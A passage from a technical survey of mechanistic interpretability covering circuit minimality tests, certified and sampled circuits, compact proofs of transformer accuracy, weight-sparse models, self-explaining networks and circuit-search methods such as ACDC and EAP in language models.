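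A different test, which does not come from the paper, avoids this problem by letting each removed component take any value in a fixed range, whatever values the others take. The range must include every value the component could compute in any patched run, and one can calculate suitable ranges layer by layer. This test is monotone for any number of layers, because when a component joins the circuit, the value it computes lies within its range, and the smaller circuit already had to pass with that value. But the test is stricter. In the network with ReLU pairs, the patches no longer have to cancel, so no circuit can leave out a hidden component if the tolerance is zero. In deep networks, the ranges may become so wide that deletion removes very few components.

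In their experiment on minimality, Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel of the input to change by up to 0.01 and each pixel of the image that supplied the patches by up to 0.012. The patching region therefore contains the input region, but they neither checked nor enforced closure. Their main experiment patches with zeros, which the theorem does not cover. The verifier proves that the circuits in both experiments are faithful in the region tested, but nothing proves that they are subset-minimal. Checking each remaining component once more would at least show whether a circuit is locally minimal.

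### Blocking sets and lower bounds

When the test is monotone, a user can also find out how far a circuit is from the smallest possible size. A *blocking set* is a group of components from which every passing circuit must include at least one. With a monotone test, a group is a blocking set exactly when the full network fails the test with that group removed. Blocking sets play the same role as contrastive sets of features, so the smallest circuits are the smallest sets that contain at least one component from every blocking set.

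Niels and Iván describe a network in which component A performs one half of a task and B1 performs the other half while suppressing a substitute, B2. If B1 is removed, B2 takes over. The network fails if A is removed or if both B1 and B2 are removed, but it still works if only B1 or only B2 is removed.

Hadad and colleagues' algorithm searches for blocking sets in order of size. It finds only one with a single component, {A}. The smallest set that hits {A} is {A}, so every passing circuit has at least one component, but {A} alone fails the test. The algorithm then searches pairs and finds {B1, B2}. Hitting both blocking sets takes at least two components, and {A, B1} passes, so it is a smallest circuit.

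Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on circuit size, since a passing circuit must include at least one component from each set on the list. If deletion returns a circuit of 12 components and the bound is 10, the circuit has at most two more components than necessary. Solvers can often compute a smallest hitting set, so the harder part may be finding the blocking sets. A network with 34 components has 6,579 groups of one to three components, and checking each group takes one verifier call. Calls for groups of the same size do not depend on one another's results, so they can run in parallel, unlike the calls in greedy deletion.

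The bound can be wrong if the test is not monotone. The XOR network fails the test if any one of v1 to v5 is removed, so the algorithm treats each of them as a blocking set of size one. The smallest set that hits all five blocking sets is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which passes the test. The algorithm would report it as a smallest circuit, although {v1} also passes.

### Sampled and certified circuits

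Hadad and colleagues tested greedy deletion on four small image networks. One classifies photographs (CIFAR-10), one handwritten digits (MNIST) and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. The components were neurons in the digit network and image filters in the others.

For each network, Hadad and colleagues searched for at least 100 circuits, each based on three images, which came from the same class in the classification tasks. They replaced removed components with zeros. A circuit passed if its score for the correct class, or its estimate in the case of TaxiNet, stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's. The sampled version checked this only on the three images. The certified version checked it for every small change to their pixels. For this check, they placed the network and the circuit side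 by side with a shared input and used a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the network | 72 | 34 | 48 | 8 |
| Average size, sampled | 16.5 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Average size, certified | 19.2 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Faithful throughout the region, sampled | 46.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Faithful throughout the region, certified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
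| Average time, sampled | 0.23 s | 0.31 s | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
| Average time, certified | 2,971 s | 612 s | 991 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits were 2% to 26% larger on average, so the sampled ones were usually missing only a few components. On the digit network, the average certified circuit included about four neurons that the sampled one lacked and left out about one that the sampled one had.

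The sampled method was a weak baseline because it never tested altered images. Testing a few hundred of them, or searching for ones that cause a failure, would probably have caught many of the unfaithful circuits with a fraction of the verifier's computation, though without a guarantee.

The results also depend on the size of the region. When Hadad and colleagues raised the permitted change per pixel on MNIST from 0.005 to 0.05, the share of sampled circuits that were faithful throughout the region fell from 46% to zero, and the certified circuits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons. Only 25 of the 34 neurons can affect this test, since the other nine are the outputs for the wrong digits, so the larger certified circuits contained neurons that were certainly unnecessary. The algorithm probably kept them because the verifier ran out of time. On TaxiNet, with a permitted change of 0.01, the certified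 circuits contained 7.9 of the 8 filters and so explain almost nothing.

The choice of test affects circuit size just as much. On MNIST, with a permitted change of 0.01, certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons when they only had to preserve half of the correct digit's lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 when all ten outputs had to stay within a tolerance of 4.

A circuit can also depend on which examples the investigator chose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this by running any existing search method on random subsets of the data and certifying which decisions to include a component are stable. This guarantees stability but does not show that the circuit is minimal.

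### Certified patches

In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the images fixed and varied the patches. They searched for circuits by patching with zeros, by patching with averages over 100 training images, or by using a verifier that covered all the activations produced by slightly altered versions of the same image. They then checked whether the circuits stayed faithful under all the patches the verifier covered.

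| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros: size | 65.1 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 5.8 |
| Zeros: faithful under all patches | 46.4% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 57.1% |
| Averages: size | 64.1 | 19.2 | 33.4 | 5.4 |
| Averages: faithful under all patches | 33.3% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 63.3% |
| Certified: size | 65.6 | 17.0 | 34.3 | 5.4 |
| Certified: time | 5,409 s | 715 s | 2,907 s | 176 s |

All the certified circuits were faithful under all the patches, and on MNIST they were also the smallest. The CIFAR-10 percentages are less certain than the others because they exclude the 31% of cases in which the final check timed out. The CIFAR-10 circuits contain about 90% of the network, partly because the tolerance was only 0.1, compared with 2 in the first experiment.

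These certificates give limited information about the removed components because the patches come from images nearly identical to the original, so a removed neuron behaves almost as if it were still there. If no change to the image were permitted, even the empty circuit would be certified. On MNIST, certified circuits had 11.3 neurons when each pixel could change by 0.005, and 23.2 when it could change by 0.05. Testing whether a neuron carries information about the digit would require patches from images of other digits.

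### How small were the circuits?

Hadad and colleagues tested minimality on 50 MNIST images, with both requirements combined. They compared binary search, one deletion pass, and the hitting-set method with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Binary search was the fastest but returned the largest circuits. Deletion took longer and found smaller ones. The hitting-set method was the slowest, even with 14 processes running in parallel.

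No circuit was smaller than its lower bound. In some runs the deletion circuit matched the bound, and in some the hitting set passed the test, which would make it a smallest circuit if the test is monotone. The procedure returned an empty circuit for one image, which Hadad and colleagues left out of the results.

Finding a circuit smaller than its bound would have proved that the test is not monotone, but finding none is only weak evidence that the test is monotone. In the XOR network, deletion returns five components, which matches the false bound, and neither method finds the one-component circuit. An exhaustive search of a much smaller network would give better evidence, because it would reveal any small circuits that both methods miss.

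### The cost of each check

A deletion pass on the CIFAR-10 network needs only 72 checks, but each check took about 41 seconds on average with a verifier, compared with about 3 milliseconds with sampling. At 41 seconds per check, repeated passes could take up to 30 hours for one circuit. Even if checks were no slower on a network with 10,000 components, binary search would take about ten minutes and one deletion pass would take nearly five days. Hadad and colleagues write that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, remain a major challenge for verifiers.

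## Do trained networks have usable structure, or can it be trained in?

Researchers disagree about whether trained networks are easier to explain than the worst cases in the hardness proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training may produce structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they interpret the experiments so far as evidence against this. Search heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts, and the results vary widely with the task and the settings. Other researchers have shown, using small trained networks whose mechanisms are understood, that knowing the mechanism means much less computation is needed to prove how well the network performs. Networks can also be trained so that small explanations are more common. Neither approach has yet produced a proof that an explanation of a trained network is minimal.

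When a heuristic fails on a network, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks usable structure. The earlier network whose components cancel in pairs has a very simple structure, but greedy deletion does badly on it because the algorithm doesn't use the pairing. An algorithm designed around the pairing would find the one-component circuit immediately.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

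A *compact proof* guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs with less calculation than running the network on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over the 16.8 million possible inputs.

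Each model has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number five below the largest gets about 1/480 as much weight. The last number in the input also affects the output directly, but only slightly.

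This mechanism reduces the number of inputs that a proof has to check. The model is right if every wrong answer scores lower than the right one. The wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score is a weighted average of contributions from the four positions, plus a term that depends only on the last number. Multiplying this difference by the total weight turns it into a plain sum over positions, and the model is right if that sum is negative for every wrong answer. If the order of the numbers made no difference, the sum for the input (10, 50, 20, 30) would be half the sum for (10, 50, 10, 30) plus half the sum for (20, 50, 20, 30), so a model that is right on both of those inputs would also be right on the first.

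So the proof only needs to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Order has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order each time. It takes about 2^25 arithmetic operations, four million times fewer than the 2^47 for brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

A still shorter proof uses the fact that the head gives almost no weight to numbers well below the largest. The proof assumes that each of these numbers does as much harm as the worst of them could, instead of checking them one by one. This leaves pairs of numbers to check rather than triples, which cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

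The attention scores also have a simple form. They fill a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The rows are nearly identical because the score depends almost entirely on the number attended to. The table is therefore close to *rank one*, and its main component is about 600 times as large as the next. With v possible numbers and an internal width of d, a program can find the main component in about vd² operations, whereas calculating the whole table takes about v²d. In these models v is 64 and d is 32, so this step becomes only about twice as fast. The total computation did not fall because other parts of the model still needed full calculations.

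| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Triples of numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with effects of the same number not combined | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Pairs and rank-one attention, careful limit on the remainder | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Pairs and rank-one attention, crude limit on the remainder | 2^22 | 28.4% |

The last two rows show how much unexplained weights weaken the guarantee. Once the main component is separated out, the proof has to assume that the rest of the table does as much harm as possible, and a crude limit on that harm more than halves the guarantee. When Gross and colleagues applied the crude limit to the direct effect of the last number instead, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%.

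The problem gets worse when errors compound. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and simplifying each one separately introduces small errors. The worst-case combined error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee becomes useless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

Compact proofs reduce the computation needed to check an explanation, but they do not show that it is minimal. Researchers also had to find the mechanism before writing the proof, which was much of the difficult work. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as setting everything unexplained to its most harmful values, which resembles the earlier circuit test that lets removed components take any value in a fixed range. Under that test, greedy deletion would find a list of parts to explain from which nothing more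 could be removed, but the actual proofs use estimates that may not improve with every part explained.

### One run instead of thousands

Symmetry can shorten a proof even more. Suppose a network adds hours on a 12-hour clock, and its score for each candidate answer depends only on how far the candidate is from the correct sum. The scores for 3 + 4 are then the same as the scores for 0 + 0, shifted by seven hours, so checking 0 + 0 is enough to show whether the network gets all 144 sums right.

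In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found an approximate symmetry of this kind in networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealized network with exact symmetry. Because of this symmetry, the right answer beats the best wrong one by the same margin on every input, so a single run is enough to find the margin. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized scores on each input. Wherever this difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right.

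For 100 trained networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The advantage grows with the number of rearrangements. But the guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for only about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks without a useful guarantee did not follow the proposed mechanism. Wu and colleagues found no departure from the mechanism in 55% of the networks, and the guaranteed accuracy for these averaged 91.7%.

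The method also exposed a gap in an earlier explanation, that each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements alike. Proofs based on this explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Experiments that altered parts of a network had given results consistent with the explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which it could not be true. A good guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against one, because the proof may be too crude.

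The mechanism determines how small some circuits can be. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors from a certain set. For two of the patterns that networks learn, the smallest such sets have 5 and 10 vectors, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons. The networks learn the pattern with the 25-neuron minimum more often. These minimums apply only to circuits that use this mechanism, and a circuit that works differently could be smaller.

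### Do these cases generalize?

In both examples, researchers knew the mathematics of the task before they looked inside the network. Even with that knowledge, parts of a network can stay unexplained for a long time. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) recounts that early explanations of networks trained on clock arithmetic either left the hidden layer unexplained or listed its output for every input, without compressing anything. The paper explains the layer as approximating an integral, and Wu and colleagues note that this makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time.

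Other tiny networks have been hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, the largest network the center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

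The center is nevertheless optimistic about structure in general. *Low probability estimation* describes its conjecture that anything you can estimate by running a network on random inputs, you can estimate at least as well by using the network's structure. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes this as a practical goal for interpretability: estimate a network's error without samples, as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. *AlgZoo* states that reaching this goal for a network with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough", although the center considers it easier than fully understanding the network.

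The successes show that some trained networks are far easier to reason about than the worst case, once somebody understands them. But an efficient search for circuits would need an algorithm that finds the useful structure by itself, and the successes do not show that this is possible. Adolfi and colleagues' caution on this point is reasonable, though the structure could still exist even if nobody has a method for finding it yet.

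*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how proofs about larger models could, in principle, be built from features learned from their activations. Such a proof loses accuracy wherever several of these features affect the same neuron, so it would work best in networks whose parts interact little.

### Training networks with few connections

Training can guarantee a useful structure by fixing the model's form, as with monotone networks and neural additive models, but both forms restrict what the model can compute. A less restrictive approach is to train an ordinary network with most of its connections removed.

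Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models had only about 1 in 1,000 left. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages representations that spread one concept over many neurons.

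They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they gave every node an on-off switch and used gradient descent to reduce both the task error and the number of active nodes. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. Nodes that were switched off were held at their average activation. At any level of task error, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

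The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that distinction to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

Another circuit gives better evidence that the method can find real mechanisms. This circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

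Models trained to be sparse need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. This was still difficult a year later, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026).

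Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These experiments connect single signals in the two models but do not give a minimal circuit for the dense model.

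### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A small circuit that does well on a task may still work differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiments with models trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only some did, and by a smaller margin.

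Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task: after a sentence such as "when Rita left," it should predict "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this behaviour. The circuit for the real task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. So the search can create new behaviour through the choice of what to remove, as well as uncover circuits that the model uses.

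In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, apparently because they predicted the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on these same-gender sentences. *Certified Circuits* certifies that a circuit stays the same when some examples change, but this would not rule out the mistake, because all the examples in the search fit both the right rule and the wrong one.

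Part of the problem may be how transformers rescale their activations. Suppose many nodes each push the output slightly towards the right answer. If the search removes most of them, the model's final rescaling step amplifies the few that remain, and these can seem sufficient. When Drori forced the circuits to use the full model's scaling factors, they became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

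Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, so his results do not directly show that the original circuits are wrong. When Drori used averages, his circuit for choosing "he" or "she" grew to around 100 nodes, and he suspects such circuits may be more faithful. He also stresses that the fault is in the search, not necessarily in sparse training.

Separate evidence indicates that sparse training changes the models themselves. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. This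 method does not search for circuits, so it avoids the problem that Drori found. However, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule.

### Does sparsity make minimality provable?

Having few connections does not make a smallest circuit easy to find in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard even for the networks built earlier from graphs, which are sparse because each line neuron takes input from only two point neurons. For a graph with 10,000 points and 30,000 lines, about 1 in 3,000 of the possible weights is nonzero, which makes the network sparser than any that Gao and colleagues trained.

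Sparsity does not make the faithfulness test monotone either, because the remaining weights can be positive or negative and their effects can cancel. Gao and colleagues' search is not guaranteed to find a minimal circuit. It often left in nodes with almost no effect, which they removed by hand. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time.

Sparsity does provide a small set of candidates. The circuit for closing strings has 9 connections and therefore only 512 possible subcircuits. A program could test them all and prove which is the smallest that works on the chosen examples, though the result would be minimal only among those 512. A circuit with 16 times as many connections would have about 2 × 10^43 subcircuits, too many to test one by one.

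A stricter test could remove the need to try every subcircuit. A commenter on Drori's post recommends removing random or deliberately harmful selections of the nodes outside a circuit, instead of all of them, so that a circuit is less likely to pass because of one convenient combination of removals. If the behaviour had to survive the removal of every possible selection, the test would be monotone for any network, because adding nodes to a circuit only reduces the set of selections to test. Greedy deletion would then return a subset-minimal circuit. But checking every selection is a form of the robustness question that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard, and the circuit would have to include both nodes of any pair whose effects cancel. Testing random selections takes little compute but gives no guarantee.

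Later work has tried other kinds of sparsity and larger models. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In their main model, trained on children's stories, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of five layers can be active at any word. Reducing the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 worsened predictions about as much as making the layers 2.3 times wider improved them. They also looked for circuits that reproduce the model's prediction for a single prompt. In 14 of 15 cases, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

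This design automatically narrows the search. For a ten-word prompt, at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active, and replacing the rest with zeros changes nothing. Those 400 still have far too many subsets to test, so Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the prediction and added them with a search that keeps several promising circuits at a time. This search does not guarantee a minimal circuit, and each circuit explains only one prompt.

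*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes weight-sparse models with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in formal proofs. These models are large for this area of research, but 10% to 75% of the weights in the sparse versions are nonzero, far more than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. According to the paper, conclusions about the models' circuits depend on how the circuits are extracted.

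### Networks that output their own explanations

A network can learn to propose a sufficient set of input features along with each prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) call this *sufficient subset training* in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They motivate it by proving that, for ReLU networks with n input features, even finding a sufficient set within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest is as hard as the hardest problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

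Their networks give every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each input passes through the network twice. The second time, the features in the explanation keep their values and the others change. Training minimizes the sum

prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss measures errors on the original task. The faithfulness loss is high if the second prediction differs from the first, and the size loss is the sum of the feature scores. λ and ξ weight the faithfulness and size losses. Without the size loss, the network could select every feature.

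Training can set the features outside the explanation to fixed values such as zero, set them to random values, or use an attack to search for small changes to them that alter the prediction. The table compares networks trained with attacks to ordinary networks explained after training by two methods, Anchors and SIS. "Survived" is the share of test images whose prediction stayed the same under attack while the explanation's pixels were held fixed.

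| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Large photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: share of image | 1.4% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Trained: survived | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Trained: time | 0.000001 s | 0.00001 s | 0.0001 s |
| Anchors: share of image | 9.0% | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| Anchors: survived | 97.5% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| Anchors: time | 0.11 s | 0.8 s | 119 s |
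| SIS: share of image | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| SIS: survived | 98.1% | 84.6% | 77.3% |
| SIS: time | 4.3 s | 195 s | 262 s |

The clearest gain is speed, because the network produces the explanation along with its prediction. Training takes at least twice as long as usual, and longer still when it includes attacks. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on digits but fell by 1.96 points on small photographs and 4.7 points on large ones.

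The explanation sizes are harder to compare because the methods explain different networks. Training against attacks can make a network's predictions more stable whether or not any pixels are fixed, and a very stable network needs only a small explanation. The small explanations may therefore partly reflect a more stable network rather than a better choice of pixels.

Explanations of text were much longer. For film reviews, the trained networks selected 29% of the words when a neutral symbol replaced the rest, and the prediction stayed the same in 98% of cases. When random words replaced the rest, the networks selected 50%, and the prediction stayed the same in 96% of cases. With the neutral symbol, SIS preserved the prediction almost as often while selecting only 23% of the words. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the trained networks selected 39% of the words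 and preserved the prediction in 96% of cases, while SIS selected 13% and preserved it in 49%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tasks.

Random replacement has a further weakness, because the same network selects the explanation and learns to interpret it. It could learn a code in which certain blank pixels at the edge of an image stand for the digit 3. These pixels are blank in images of every digit, but they would stand out among random values. They would pass the test without containing anything a person would recognize as a reason for the prediction. Bassan and colleagues report explanations of digits that cover only 0.65% of the image, about five pixels, when the other pixels are random. The small size alone does not show that the network uses such a code, but it is a reason to check which pixels the network selects.

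All these experiments measure sufficiency but don't prove it, since an attack can miss a change that would alter the prediction. On ImageNet, the attack changed the prediction for 19% of the explanations. The training also doesn't guarantee that a set is minimal. When ξ is close to 0, the explanations cover about half of the features, probably because the scores stay near their random starting values, about half of which exceed 0.5.

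A verifier could supply the missing proof for networks small enough to verify. If the features outside a set may change freely within a region, adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so greedy deletion can start from any set that passes the test. On digits, the average explanation has about 11 of the 784 pixels. One call to the verifier would check whether those pixels are sufficient, and 11 more would reduce them to a subset-minimal set, compared with 784 calls for a search that starts from the whole image. If the first call failed, the program would have to add pixels before deleting any. This shortcut does not work when the other features take fixed values such as zero, because restoring one of them can change the prediction, just as restoring a component can break a working circuit.

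## How do these conditions apply to circuits in language models?

The conditions that make a circuit search reliable mostly fail in language models. Some attention heads make the right answer less likely, so adding a component can make a passing circuit fail. Others take over only when the usual heads are removed, so removing components one at a time can make important ones look useless. No common search method guarantees even a locally minimal circuit, and very different circuits can pass the same test. Researchers can still find the smallest circuit exactly if they narrow the search to about 15 components, but the result holds only for those components and the inputs they tested.

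Much of the evidence comes from *indirect object identification* (IOI), a task with prompts such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", which the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers usually measure the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. They often study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. They typically patch the components outside a circuit by copying in activations from a run on a *counterfactual* prompt, such as one with other names.

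### What the search methods compute

Researchers usually treat a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and *MLP blocks* (the layers of ordinary neurons), and its edges carry the output of one node to a later one. The graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges.

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an early automatic method for finding circuits, in 2023. Like greedy deletion, it tests one edge at a time. Starting near the output, it replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from the counterfactual prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy the word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The largest model's graph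 has 80,581 edges, of which ACDC kept 2.8% on average. The whole search took about 736 GPU hours.

A single deletion pass guarantees a subset-minimal circuit only if the test is monotone, and ACDC does not apply a fixed test, because its threshold limits how much each removal may change the output but not the total change. For one circuit in the largest model, the threshold was 0.00063, yet the final KL divergence from the full model was 0.50. The paper's formula applies the limit to the total change, but that cannot be right, because the totals it reports are at least 150 times the threshold. ACDC therefore guarantees none of the four grades of minimality.

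ACDC's result also depends on the order in which it deletes edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on IOI several times, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer of GPT-2. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward runs and one backward run, instead of checking each edge separately. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the edge's signals on the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to that signal. The estimate can be badly wrong if the response levels off. Suppose the output is min(x, 1), where the signal x is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but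 the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. With points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.8.

*RelP* (2025) describes a scoring rule that estimated the effects of patching more accurately than gradients did, particularly for MLP blocks. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, gradient-based scores did not yield reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers patched the attention heads directly.

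Once every edge has a score, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, enlarges the circuit until it reaches 85% faithfulness. A circuit that grows one edge at a time and stops as soon as it reaches the faithfulness threshold is quasi-minimal, because removing the last edge would put it back below the threshold. If the circuit grows in larger steps, it may not even be quasi-minimal.

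*Edge pruning* trains on-off switches for all the edges together, much as Gao and colleagues did for the nodes of weight-sparse transformers. Joint training can account for edges that matter only in combination, but gradient descent may converge to a circuit that is larger than necessary, so this method doesn't guarantee any grade either.

Repeated passes of deletion under a fixed test would make any of these circuits locally minimal. For ACDC's circuits in the largest Pythia model, the first pass would take about 2,300 checks. Papers do not always distinguish between grades of minimality. For example, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) calls a circuit minimal if removing any single component lowers performance enough, which is only local minimality.

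### What the benchmark scores reward

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing circuit searches. A circuit's score is the share of the logit difference it recovers, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. Each method supplies circuits with between 0.1% and 50% of the edges, and the benchmark averages how far their scores are from 1, so a lower average is better. The table gives the results for IOI, with a dash where there is no result. The last two rows come from a public competition on the same benchmark, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes.

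| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Trained switches | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Filtered scores, edges chosen by a solver | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

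Patching each edge separately measures its effect exactly, but on Qwen it did far worse than the approximations. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge alone may not predict the effect of removing many together. Results were weaker on harder tasks. On difficult science questions, the best score for Llama was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random scores.

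The solver in the last row replaces greedy selection, but it uses estimated scores, so its solution is exact only for those estimates. The filter drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign across samples of the data.

These scores give little weight to small circuits. A method would score about 0.03, similar to the better methods in the table, if its circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 3% of the edges and everything with more. Many useful circuits have fewer than 3% of the edges. Makou and colleagues compared circuits of the sizes ACDC found. On the larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2% to 15%.

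### What freezing attention makes easy

Attribution graphs explain a model's behavior on a single prompt in terms of *latents* (usually called "features"), which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network has learned to pick out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the method first replaces each MLP block with a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the block using latents, only a few of which are active at a time. It then freezes three things at their values on the prompt: which neurons are on, how strongly each head attends to each word, and how much the model rescales its activations.

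Freezing removes the products that make a transformer hard to analyse. A head multiplies its attention weight on a word by the information at that word, and both can change with the input. Suppose a head gives "Anna" an attention weight of 0.7, a latent at that word has activation 2, and the connection from the latent to the output has strength 1.5. The latent contributes 0.7 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.1 to the output. In the frozen model, the attention weight stays at 0.7, so doubling the activation doubles the contribution to 4.2. In the real model, the change might also raise the attention weight to 0.9, making the contribution 5.4.

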